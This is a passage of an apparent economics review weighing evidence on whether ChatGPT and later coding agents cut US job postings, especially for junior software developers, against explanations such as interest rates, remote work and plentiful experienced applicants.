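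If higher interest rates caused the gap, occupations exposed to AI should be unusually sensitive to rates. Researchers disagree about whether they are. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that they are, because so many exposed workers are in finance and technology. Lodefalk and colleagues found no correlation between exposure and rate sensitivity in Sweden. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a negative correlation in the United States, where construction is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for rate sensitivity left their estimated gap for the youngest workers at about 18 percent.

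That adjustment is weaker than it looks. The sensitivity scores come from a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues, which measured how occupations responded to earlier rate changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these scores mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Higher rates can make it harder for startups to raise money, which is different from the drop in demand that builders face when mortgage rates rise.

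Education adds to the uncertainty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation together, the gap shrank from 18 percent to about 5 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Atkinson and Yamco, also of the Dallas Fed, had already warned that education might explain the link between exposure and falling employment. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect along with the effects of other causes.

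Stricter comparisons can also change when the effect seems to start. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared young workers in different occupations at the same firm, which removes changes that affect the whole firm. With this comparison, the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors at least partly caused the earlier declines. This suggests that estimates showing a large effect of AI in early 2023 probably include some of the slump.

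### An earlier wave of AI

Economists were using postings to study AI well before ChatGPT. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, followed US online vacancies from 2010 to 2018, when companies mostly used AI for narrow tasks such as recognising images or predicting sales. Establishments whose work was better suited to the AI of the time advertised for more AI specialists, cut other hiring and changed the skills they asked for in the remaining postings.

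This is evidence of substitution from a period without a pandemic boom or a sudden rise in interest rates. Yet the 2020 working paper from the same project found no discernible link between exposure and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The two results are compatible. If exposed establishments account for 5 percent of an occupation's postings and cut them by 10 percent, the occupation loses only 0.5 percent, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. Other employers may also hire the workers exposed establishments no longer want.

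Later researchers have mostly used the study as a model for research design rather than as a forecast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noted in their 2025 review that the AI of the 2010s had raised similar fears without causing widespread job losses. Dodini and Smith's analysis of Texas firms also measures exposure from the jobs an employer offered before the technology spread. Unlike the earlier study, which couldn't detect an effect on whole occupations, theirs finds one. Generative AI may be having a larger effect than earlier AI did, or the slump may have hit exposed occupations in a way that nothing did between 2010 and 2018.

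### What ChatGPT's release date can identify

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so neither it nor anything built on it can have caused a decline that began that February. AI might have affected software jobs a little earlier than other work exposed to AI, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022. But that was still after the decline began, and Copilot then did little more than complete lines of code.

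If employers had quickly replaced developers with ChatGPT after its release, job postings in exposed occupations would have dropped sharply within a few quarters, and the New York Fed's event study should have shown a break. It showed none, which is good evidence against a large, immediate effect across those occupations.

AI could affect job postings gradually, without causing a sudden break in the trend. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for businesses until August 2023. In the last quarter of that year, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. The technology also improved continuously. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the longest tasks AI models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to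 every three months since 2024. They call ChatGPT's launch a "faulty natural experiment" because it was a jump in public awareness rather than in what AI could do.

This makes the stable gap after 2023 in the New York data more informative than the lack of a break in 2022. If AI were gradually replacing workers in exposed occupations, the gap should have widened as firms adopted better tools. It did widen in the Dallas data, so explaining why the two datasets differ would do more to show whether AI is replacing these workers than another estimate of what happened in the months after ChatGPT.

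Employers' expectations make it even harder to date AI's effect on hiring. An employer may stop hiring junior developers because it thinks AI will soon do their work, long before the tools are good enough. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans to match. This makes early cuts based on expectations less likely, though they remain possible at firms that follow AI closely, as many software firms do.

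The research tax rule that Cowx and colleagues studied took effect at different times for similar companies, depending on when their financial years ended. Spending in the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. The effect of ChatGPT is much harder to study this way because it became available to almost every American employer on the same day. Researchers can instead compare firms by when they gave their developers AI tools, but firms choose that date themselves, and one that is trying to save money may buy the tools and freeze hiring in the same month.

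## Comparing junior and senior software postings

When a technology company freezes hiring, it stops advertising for developers at every level. Junior and senior postings also come largely from the same employers, who faced the same interest rates and tax rule. Comparing the two should therefore remove much of the effect of the slump that began in 2022. Early AI tools overlapped most with junior work, so if they reduced the need for developers, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones.

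Westby and colleagues found that junior software postings in Lightcast's data fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones in the year after ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed's study, which covered all occupations highly exposed to AI, found no such gap.

### When experienced applicants are plentiful

The comparison assumes that without AI, the slump would have reduced junior and senior postings by the same percentage. That is doubtful, because employers get more applications per job in a slump and can ask for more experience. Westby and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in weak labour markets, some of it by their team member Alicia Modestino.

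Suppose employers advertise 100 developer jobs, of which 30 are junior (requiring three years of experience or less) and 70 are senior (requiring at least four). Layoffs elsewhere then bring in experienced applicants, and employers raise the requirement for three of the junior jobs from two years to five. There are now 27 junior postings and 73 senior ones, so the ratio of junior to senior postings has dropped from 0.43 to 0.37, although employers still want to hire 100 developers. Changing 10 percent of the junior postings lowered the ratio by 14 percent because each change reduces the junior count and increases the senior count.

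Beginners lose those three jobs whatever the reason, but the counts alone can't show whether employers raised their requirements because AI could do the simpler work or because better applicants were available.

### The fall after ChatGPT's release

Westby and colleagues used postings for software developers in US metropolitan areas from roughly the 12 months before and after November 2022. They called a posting junior if it asked for three or fewer years of experience and senior if it asked for four or more. They excluded postings that gave no number and counted the rest by experience level, job title, area and month, which turned 575,397 postings into 54,456 counts.

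The difference-in-differences regression uses the logarithm of each count. The coefficient for junior postings after the release ranged only from −0.151 to −0.167, depending on the controls for job title, area, firm size and industry. Since e^−0.151 is 0.86, the smaller estimate implies that junior postings fell by 14 percent relative to senior ones. In the event study, the gap stayed close to zero before November 2022 and was negative throughout the following year.

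That is better evidence than the comparisons between occupations, many of which show a gap opening too early. However, in discussing industries, Westby and colleagues write that junior postings began to contract relative to senior ones in mid-2022. That is several months before ChatGPT's release and hard to reconcile with a gap that stayed flat until November.

In a regression comparing software with all other computer and mathematical occupations, junior postings in the other occupations fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ones, and junior software postings fell by a further 11 to 13 percent. A large part of the junior decline was therefore common to computing jobs in general. The cause could be the tech slump, or it could be AI, since language models can also do some of the work of data scientists and web designers.

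The estimates also aren't quite consistent. Adding the extra 11 to 13 percent fall in software to the 14 percent fall shared with other computing jobs gives a total of about 25 percent for software, but the main estimate is 14 percent. Westby and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, so the extra fall deserves less confidence than the main result.

Another check uses a synthetic control, a weighted blend of comparison groups chosen to resemble the affected group before the event. Westby and colleagues looked for a blend of computing occupations that matched software's number of postings and its ratio of junior to senior postings in the year before ChatGPT's release, with each occupation limited to 20 percent of the weight. Database administrators, data scientists, web designers and a catch-all group of computer occupations each received the full 20 percent, and network architects and support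 specialists made up the rest. Westby and colleagues describe the same pattern with this blend as with all other computing jobs, but give no separate estimate. Because four occupations reached the limit, it seems that a closer match would have relied on fewer occupations.

Postings for mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay but do more hands-on work, showed no clear break. This is evidence against the idea that employers were turning away from junior technical staff in general. The comparison is less informative about the effect of plentiful applicants, because mechanical engineering didn't go through the same hiring boom and bust as software. The estimates were also noisy, so a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed.

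Differences between employers give mixed evidence on whether AI caused the relative fall in junior postings. Junior postings fell by about 20 percent relative to senior ones at the largest firms and by 13 percent at the rest, which fits AI as the cause because large firms tend to adopt new technology first. The relative fall was about 20 percent in industries with many developer postings, 4 percent in those with a moderate number and 23 percent in those with very few, whereas AI would be expected to cause larger falls in industries that employ more developers. The 23 percent figure comes from only 198 counts, so it may be a fluke.

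### Postings that state no experience

More than a third of software postings in the full dataset don't specify how much experience the employer wants, which doesn't mean that none is needed. Westby and colleagues' summary statistics suggest that employers may have changed how often they omit this information.

| Experience requested | October 2021 | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
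| Three years or fewer | 20.9% | 20.2% | 14.5% |
| Four years or more | 47.8% | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| None stated | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.6% |

In the year to October 2023, the junior share fell by almost 6 percentage points, but the senior share rose by only a little over 1. Most of the difference went to postings that didn't state how much experience they required. On these figures, the ratio of junior to senior postings fell by 30 percent. If all the extra postings with no stated requirement were for junior jobs whose employers had stopped stating one, the ratio would have fallen by only 9 percent.

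That is the worst case, and two individual months may not be representative. Using the whole period, Westby and colleagues estimate that after ChatGPT's release the blank share fell by 1.5 points, the junior share fell by 2.6, and the senior share rose by 4.1. On that estimate, blank postings don't explain the junior decline.

They also trained a statistical model to classify each blank posting as junior or senior from its skills, title, pay, employer and other details. It was right 74 percent of the time on postings that did state a requirement. Adding its predictions to the count didn't change the timing of the shift or make it smaller. However, the model's inputs included the month and year, and junior jobs became rarer in its training data after November 2022, so it could have learned to predict "senior" more often for later dates. Training it without dates, and only on postings from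 before the release, would make the check more independent.

### Higher requirements under the same title

The average experience that software postings asked for rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years in the third quarter of 2023. This could have happened because employers advertised fewer jobs with junior titles, or because they asked for more experience under the same titles. Westby and colleagues separated the two effects with a shift-share decomposition. It uses the same arithmetic as Wang and colleagues' split between reallocation and redesign, but with required experience in place of AI exposure. Here is an invented example with two titles.

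| Title | Share before | Years before | Share after | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Lead developer | 0.60 | 5.0 | 0.65 | 5.4 |
| Average | | 3.80 | | 4.49 |

The average rises by 0.69 years, which breaks down as follows:

- Higher requirements within titles: 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.56
- Change in the mix of titles: (−0.05 × 2) + (0.05 × 5) = 0.15
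- Interaction: (−0.05 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.4) = −0.02, because the title whose requirement rose most became less common

In the real data, employers hardly changed the titles they advertised but asked for more experience within them. Higher requirements within titles added about 0.35 years (roughly four months), and the change in the mix of titles added about 0.01 years. A count of postings by job title would have shown almost none of this increase.

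Westby and colleagues conclude that employers raised their requirements for the same roles. The decomposition can't quite show that, because "software engineer" can describe jobs at several levels. Suppose a firm posts ten jobs with that title, five requiring two years of experience and five requiring six, for an average of four. If it then drops three of the junior jobs, the average rises to 4.9. The whole increase appears within the title, although the firm hasn't changed the requirement for any job it still advertises.

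The change doesn't seem to come from different employers entering the market. Among employers that advertised the same title in the same area both before and after ChatGPT's release, the share of postings asking for three years of experience or less fell from 21.7 percent in October 2022 to 14.7 percent a year later.

The skills in the remaining junior postings provide weaker evidence. Westby and colleagues report that these postings shifted towards communication, problem solving and attention to detail. They calculated the junior share of all postings that mentioned each skill and compared it with a straight line fitted to the previous 13 months. For interpersonal communication, the line had dropped to zero by November 2023, so the actual share of 21 percent looked like an increase of 21 points. The next largest increase, for problem solving, was less than 4 points.

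Knowing about AI didn't protect junior applicants. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior software postings that asked for AI or machine-learning skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or by 46 percent, while senior ones fell by 9 percent. (Westby and colleagues give the junior fall as 86.1 percent, but that is how much larger the first number is than the second.)

### Why the New York Fed found no gap

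In Liberty Street Economics, the New York economists plotted the difference between junior and senior postings within highly exposed occupations for every quarter from 2018 to 2025. The difference fluctuated without a clear trend, and they concluded that the slowdown wasn't concentrated in entry-level jobs.

Software is only one of the occupations in the group. If developers made up a tenth of the weight, and their junior postings fell by 15 percent relative to senior ones while nothing changed elsewhere, the group's average would fall by 1.5 percent, which ordinary fluctuations could hide.

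Breadth alone may not explain the disagreement, because Revelio Labs also looked across occupations and reported in August 2025 that higher AI exposure went with lower demand for entry-level roles but not for other roles. According to *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), Revelio found that entry-level demand was 11 percent lower and senior demand 7 percent higher where exposure was 10 points higher. Like the Dallas Fed, Revelio compared occupations within industries, which may again account for part of the difference.

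The definition of "junior" probably matters more. The New York economists used Lightcast's seniority labels rather than years of experience. If these are the labels in Wang and colleagues' data, they put the great majority of postings in an intermediate group. If an employer keeps the title "software engineer" but raises the requirement from two years to five, Westby and colleagues would count one fewer junior posting and one more senior posting. Under Lightcast's labels, the posting could be intermediate both times and so be left out of the New York comparison. Since almost all the increase in required experience happened within titles, the New York measure may miss the change that Westby and colleagues found.

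The length of the window also matters, because a fall in 2023 that later reversed would dominate a 12-month estimate but look like an ordinary fluctuation in an eight-year series. The New York result is therefore good evidence that employers in exposed occupations haven't steadily abandoned jobs they describe as junior, but much weaker evidence that software employers didn't raise their experience requirements. Rerunning the New York analysis for developers alone, once with Lightcast's labels and once with years of experience, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of junior.

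### Remote work

Remote work may also have given employers a reason to avoid junior staff, separate from AI and the number of applicants. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. They cite research in which engineers who worked near their colleagues received 18.3 percent more feedback. The occupations that people can do from home are also largely the ones that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, and software developers are near the top of both.

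Lambert and Schindler studied 407 million postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, and measured the share in which employers asked for no more than three years of experience. When they considered AI exposure alone, this share fell by about 3 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations that were two standard deviations more exposed. They found a similar difference when they considered remote work alone. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

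Such closely related measures are hard to separate, and an analysis can wrongly attribute the effect of the less accurate measure to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate for it to explain their result. They also found that firms and regions that offered more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors, compared with similar firms and regions.

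Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*. Junior postings in exposed occupations fell more than senior ones, but the gap opened in 2021–22 and did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Differences in how well the occupations suited remote work accounted for the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT.

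These results weaken one of Westby and colleagues' checks. Comparing software engineers with mechanical engineers can't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because mechanical engineers do more hands-on work, which protects them from AI but also makes remote work harder. Other computing occupations are a more useful comparison because people can do most of those jobs from home too. If the extra fall in junior software postings is real, remote work is unlikely to explain it.

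Timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation. Developers started working from home in 2020, yet Westby and colleagues found that the gap stayed flat until late 2022. Employers may have accepted the cost of training people remotely while developers were scarce, then become choosier when the shortage ended. In that case, remote work and the slump would together have reduced junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, and their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

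### Firms that recruit people to introduce AI

For their main test, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for firms that were introducing generative AI instead of using exposure scores. They searched 198.8 million of Revelio's postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out jobs for "GenAI integrators", people who would build the technology into the firm's own work. They found 131,845 such postings. The 10,433 firms that posted at least one made up 3.7 percent of firms in the sample but 16 percent of its employment.

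In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment at these adopting firms moved in parallel with that at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. "Junior" means the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which depend partly on a worker's age and career history. Senior employment continued to grow faster at adopting firms than elsewhere. Job postings at adopting firms also fell relative to those at other firms from early 2023, but Hosseini and Lichtinger couldn't split that result by seniority.

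The decline came from slower hiring. Each adopting firm hired about four fewer juniors a quarter than expected, while departures also fell, by about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80 percent, but they compare it with the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller. Adopting firms hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so hiring four fewer is closer to a 25 percent drop in their junior hiring.

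The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period if it posted an integrator job at any point up to March 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first such job, which adds up to around 500 by the end of 2022. When junior employment began to fall, about 95% of the firms counted as adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to introduce AI. Some may already have been using it, but the decline could also reflect something else these firms had in common.

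Hosseini and Lichtinger deal with this by aligning firms by the date each posted its first integrator job. Junior employment showed no significant gap in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This timing is stronger evidence than the main comparison that AI caused the decline. But the data end in early 2025, so only firms that adopted by early 2023 could be followed for eight quarters. The result is also hard to reconcile with the main one, because if later adopters had been losing juniors since early 2023, the gap should have opened before they adopted.

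Interest rates are a less likely explanation for the drop in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, because between 2015 and 2021 these firms didn't cut junior employment more than others after unexpected rate rises. However, a firm trying to save money could still have bought AI tools and cut junior hiring together.

### Is a fall within months too fast to be AI?

A firm's junior staff can shrink by 9 percent in 18 months without any layoffs. The average adopting firm had around 225 juniors. If it hired four fewer each quarter and one fewer left, its junior staff would fall by 18 over six quarters, or 8 percent.

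It is harder to explain why firms would have made that decision in early 2023. ChatGPT had been out for only a few months, and the business version that Iscenko and Curto Millet point to didn't arrive until that August. Lambert and Schindler also think November 2022 may be too early to start looking for effects on the labour market. The business version didn't exist for most of the 12 months after ChatGPT's release that Westby and colleagues examine.

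Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do. If a firm thinks it will need fewer juniors in two years, leaving jobs unfilled now is cheaper than making layoffs later. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls began to rise steeply in the last quarter of 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. Hiring fell while departures didn't rise, which also fits this explanation. But Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they can't test it directly, and add that the fall in junior employment may prove temporary if firms overestimated AI.

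Expectations may not explain much of the fall. Executives may talk about AI to please investors without changing whom they hire. In the experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who learned more about AI's abilities didn't change their hiring plans to match. Danish firms had the same tools and news, yet del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1 percent.

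The fall in the first months after ChatGPT's release therefore probably had little to do with AI doing junior developers' work. The large number of experienced applicants is a simpler explanation, though remote work and employers' expectations may also have contributed. AI is a more plausible cause of falls from 2024 onwards, when firms had better tools and more experience using them.

The explanations also imply different outcomes in a recovery. If employers asked for more experience only because they could get it, they should ask for less as developers become harder to find. If AI has taken over the simpler work, requirements should stay high even then. Software postings on Indeed have risen since early 2025 but remain far below their 2020 level, so employers may still have plenty of experienced applicants. A high senior share during the recovery therefore wouldn't by itself show that AI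 is the cause.

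## Reading the numbers since coding agents arrived

In *AI and Job Postings*, Guillermo Gallacher of Indeed Hiring Lab reported in July 2026 that US software postings on Indeed had grown by almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while postings of all kinds had fallen by 7 percent. Software's share of all postings had therefore grown by about 24 percent (1.15/0.93 = 1.24). If coding agents were replacing developers, one would expect software postings to have kept falling as the agents improved.

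Four months later, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) seemed to contradict this result. It found that listed companies with more exposure to AI agents went on to advertise fewer jobs relative to other companies. Both results can be right, because they compare different things.

### The recovery and its timing

Coding agents arrived at about the time software postings recovered, which Gallacher calls "a coincidence that cannot be ignored". One way to examine this is to compare the software index with a measure of agent use. Borri and colleagues took one from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models. The measure counts tokens, which are chunks of text a little shorter than a word. Borri and colleagues call tokens "agentic" if they belong to a response that ends with the model calling an outside tool, for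 example to run code or edit a file.

| | Agentic share of OpenRouter tokens | Indeed software index |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1.0% | about 63 |
| April 2025 | 7.2% | about 63 |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 67.4 |
| February 2026 | 44.8% | 71.0 |
| June 2026 | 63.8% | about 73 |

The April 2025 index is back-calculated from the 14 percent rise in software postings over the year to April 2026, as reported by Burleigh (2026) in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing…*.

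More than two-fifths of the recovery came before early December 2025, when agents still made up a small part of AI use on OpenRouter. Much of that early gain only reversed a drop in early 2025, and Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) describes software postings as "essentially even" over the year to 23 January 2026. The rise in 2026 fits the spread of agents better. However, OpenRouter's shares are at best a rough guide to agent use, because it handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use and many people use Claude Code directly through Anthropic.

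Gallacher also found that occupations more exposed to AI lost more of their postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally recovered most in the last year of that period. Gallacher suggests that AI may be moving from destroying jobs to creating them, but cautions that other factors could be involved.

A reversal like this could easily happen without AI. Postings that fall a long way often rebound, and if over-hiring caused the fall, they should rebound once firms' surplus staff have left. Postings in the exposed occupations had fallen furthest, so they had the most room to recover. The software index lost about 165 points between its 2022 peak and February 2025, and had regained about 10 by June 2026. A better test would compare occupations whose postings had fallen equally far but whose exposure to AI differed.

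The reversal of the American tax rule on software costs in July 2025 may have contributed to the rise in software's share of postings, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gallacher found that the share was also rising in most of the other large economies in the comparison, though not in Germany or France. The rise was most consistent in English-speaking countries, which Gallacher thinks may have adopted agents earlier. Those countries also contain many of the world's technology hubs, so a general recovery in tech hiring would produce a similar pattern.

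Advertised pay gave little sign that employers were competing harder for developers. In Indeed Hiring Lab's update, software pay was up 2.1 percent on the year, about the same as pay across the labour market. Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, said at a *Fortune* event in May that developers with AI skills were earning a premium. Both can be true if employers are paying much more for only a few skills.

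Postings rose much more steeply in Lightcast's data than in Indeed's. According to Albany CEO's *New Tech Job Postings Hit Three-Year High* (2026), the trade association CompTIA found that active postings for software developers and engineers grew by 32.3 percent between January and April 2026. Indeed's seasonally adjusted index rose by only about 7 percent between early December and the start of May. Part of the difference is probably seasonal, since employers advertise less over the winter holidays. In CompTIA's figures, postings also grew by 42.7 percent for systems engineers and architects and by 16.1 percent for tech support, so the rise looks more like a broad recovery in tech hiring than one specific to people who write code.

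### Senior jobs and jobs with AI in the title

Gallacher found that senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the net increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of postings were senior at the start. If 71 percent already were, the mix didn't change. If half were senior and the total grew from, say, 100 to 114, senior postings rose from 50 to 60 and the others from 50 to 54. Either way, non-senior postings also grew, accounting for the other 29 percent of the increase.

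Jobs with AI in their title accounted for 37 percent of the increase, and some of these were also senior. The article's summary on Indeed Hiring Lab's website attributes "nearly all" of the gains to "senior, AI-fluent roles", but the two percentages don't establish that. The combined share of senior jobs and AI-titled jobs depends on how much the two groups overlap. If all the growth in AI-titled jobs was in senior jobs, the combined share is only 71 percent, the same as the share for senior jobs alone. If jobs in both groups made up 10 percent of the increase, the combined share is 98 percent, but then only a tenth of the growth came from jobs that were senior and had AI in the title.

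Mentions of AI anywhere in the advertisement are more common. Burleigh reports that more than 47 percent of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. There were 114 software postings that month for every 100 a year earlier, and of those 114, about 54 mentioned AI and 60 didn't. The number that didn't mention AI had therefore fallen, unless at least 40 of the original 100 already mentioned it. Burleigh concludes that the growth was in roles that involve working with AI. That may be partly true, but a mention of AI is weak evidence of what the job involves.

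The large contribution from senior roles could mean that agents complement experienced developers, or just that experienced applicants are still plentiful.

### Since the summer of 2026

At the end of June, Indeed Hiring Lab put its index for all postings at 101.0, up 1 percent over the month, and its index for software postings at about 73. Software was still far behind the overall index in mid-August. In the TrueUp figures that Rachitsky published on 10 November, growth in open engineering roles slowed from 15 percent during 2025 to 2.5 percent in the past year. Rachitsky says demand for engineers has stalled for the first time since the reports began.

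Meanwhile, agents kept spreading, and by September they accounted for 76.8 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. The wider labour market was also improving. Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026) reports the highest official total since May 2024. Software may therefore have begun to lag behind other jobs again, the opposite of what Indeed found in July. This reading is tentative because TrueUp covers tech companies worldwide, while the official total covers all kinds of employers in the United States.

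Rachitsky also gives hiring figures from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings are up 44 percent and hires are down 17 percent. Rachitsky takes this to mean that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. Employers may also be leaving advertisements up for longer, or the new openings may be outside the United States, since only the hiring figures are limited to that country.

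### Inferring exposure from share prices

Most studies of postings score occupations. Borri and colleagues scored companies instead. They couldn't observe how much each company used agents, so they worked out its exposure from its share price:

1. They calculated how fast agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew each week.
2. For each listed company, they took 26 weeks of share returns and estimated

   return = α + β × growth in agentic tokens + b × market return + error,

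   subtracting from both returns what a safe investment would have paid.
3. They rescaled the βs, which they call agentic betas, so that one unit is one standard deviation. If the betas follow a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average is more exposed than about five in six companies.

Weekly growth in agentic tokens typically varies by about 36 percentage points. In a week when growth is that much faster than usual, shares of a company with a beta of 0.02 before rescaling gain about 0.7 percent more than the market's movement would predict.

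A high beta therefore means that a company's shares do well when agent use surges, not that investors expect agents to ruin it. They may expect agents to cut its wage bill, and there is a precedent. Borri and colleagues cite work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI gained value after ChatGPT's release and then advertised fewer of the exposed jobs.

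To check that the betas had something to do with AI, Borri and colleagues searched companies' later reports to the US financial regulator. On average, about 5.5 percent of companies mentioned AI agents in a given six-month period. Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so, an increase of about a quarter over the average. The betas are therefore linked to AI, but most companies with high betas still didn't mention agents.

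### What happened to postings at exposed companies

Borri and colleagues matched 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries to 34.8 million Lightcast postings from January 2022 to July 2026. They measured growth in each company's postings by comparing its monthly average over the next three, six or nine months with its average over the previous three. They estimated how this growth varied with the agentic beta, controlling for industry and company characteristics such as size, sales growth and profitability.

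They did this both by pooling all the starting months in the data and by running an event study around 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work on longer tasks with less supervision. The event study uses each company's beta from three days before the release, so how share prices reacted to the release can't affect the measure.

| Difference in posting growth for one standard deviation more exposure | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
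|---|---|---|---|
| All starting months | −0.87% | −2.11% | −3.20% |
| After Claude Code 2.0 | −3.38% | −4.73% | −4.33% |

The three-month estimates are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the six- and nine-month estimates clearly are. From January 2024 until the release, the gap between more and less exposed companies was not statistically significant in any month. After the release, it was negative in every month up to June 2026 and largest in January, at 7.6 percent.

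Borri and colleagues added a second beta to measure exposure to overall growth in AI use. It had no significant effect, and the six-month estimate for agents after the release shrank only to 4.15 percent. The result also held, at 3.28 percent, when they compared postings for the same occupation at different companies.

Agentic exposure was associated with slower growth mainly in non-senior postings. With both betas in the model, one standard deviation more agentic exposure was associated with 4.54 percent lower growth in non-senior postings over six months, but only 0.39 percent lower growth in senior ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. Postings that asked for at least six years of experience also held up. Mid-level jobs were affected as well as entry-level ones. Junior postings did about as badly as a company's other postings, and so did those asking for no more than one year of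 experience.

Postings that expected workers to use AI tools also held up, while the rest grew 5.23 percent more slowly. Only 2.3 percent of postings expected AI use, and the difference between the two groups was borderline statistically significant.

### Could the share prices reflect something else?

An ordinary share moves by around 5 percent a week for company-specific reasons. With 26 weeks of data, the estimate of its response to a typical change in agent use therefore has an error of about 1 percentage point (5/√26). The true responses are probably smaller than that, since the response is about half a point in health, the industry with the most negative average beta. Many individual betas must therefore be mostly noise.

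Random noise would usually make the estimated effect too small, so it is unlikely to have created the result. News that affects many companies at once is a more serious problem. The event study estimates its betas over the 26 weeks from the end of March 2025. US shares plunged in April after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, then recovered into May. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter happened to rise almost sevenfold between March and May, before falling by nearly half in June.

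A company that depended on imports could have rebounded especially strongly in those weeks and ended up with a high agentic beta, even if agents were irrelevant to its business. If tariffs later forced it to cut hiring, the study would count that as an effect of agents. Makers of durable consumer goods, many of which depend on imports, have the highest average beta of any industry. Comparing companies within the same industry removes only part of this problem, because some import far more than others.

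The estimates that pool all starting months are only a partial check. Judging by the number of observations, the six-month estimate uses about seven starting months, from July 2025 to January 2026, so most of its data overlap with the event study's. Borri and colleagues repeated the pooled analysis with betas from windows of 20 to 34 weeks and got similar results. It would be useful to test a 20-week window in the event study too, because it would begin in May 2025 and leave out the April crash.

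The event date is also not ideal, because a federal government shutdown began two days after the release of Claude Code 2.0, and any company hurt by the shutdown would have cut its postings in the same months.

The kinds of jobs that exposed companies stopped advertising raise further doubts. After the release, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with an estimated 2.80 percent reduction in postings for production and transport jobs, slightly more than the 2.27 percent for management, business and science jobs, which include software. Yet agents in 2025 could do far more of an analyst's work than a lorry driver's. The reduction was also not clearly related to any of the three occupational exposure scores that Borri and colleagues tried. They take this as evidence that agents have a widespread effect, but the same pattern would be expected if the betas partly measured something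 other than agents.

Companies might be cutting hiring of every kind to pay for AI, which would explain the pattern. However, Borri and colleagues found no link between agentic exposure and capital spending once they controlled for exposure to AI in general. The explanation therefore has little support, but it remains possible because capital spending wouldn't include subscriptions to AI services.

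The study is of limited use for software because it gives no separate estimate for developers, and the effect at high-technology and telecom companies was small and statistically insignificant. Companies that sell technology may keep hiring even if they use agents heavily, because agents make their products more valuable or because they are building agents themselves.

The study's coverage is also limited. Its 1,784 companies account for about 18 percent of US postings on Lightcast, and it leaves out companies that averaged fewer than eight postings a month in 2024. The sample contains no privately owned startups or AI developers. If a listed retailer stops advertising for programmers and buys its software from a startup that is hiring, the study records the retailer's drop in postings but misses the startup's hiring.

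### Why both findings can hold

Indeed's figure is a total for one occupation, while Borri and colleagues measured a difference between companies. Suppose two companies each advertise 100 developer jobs in one year. The next year, the less exposed company advertises 118 and the more exposed one advertises 112. Total postings have risen 15 percent, but the more exposed company now advertises 5 percent fewer jobs than the other.

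The comparison between the two companies leaves out anything that raises postings equally at both, including any new demand for developers that AI creates. So the 4.73 percent estimate, like the Dallas Fed's relative estimate for Texas, can't be converted into a number of jobs lost across the economy.

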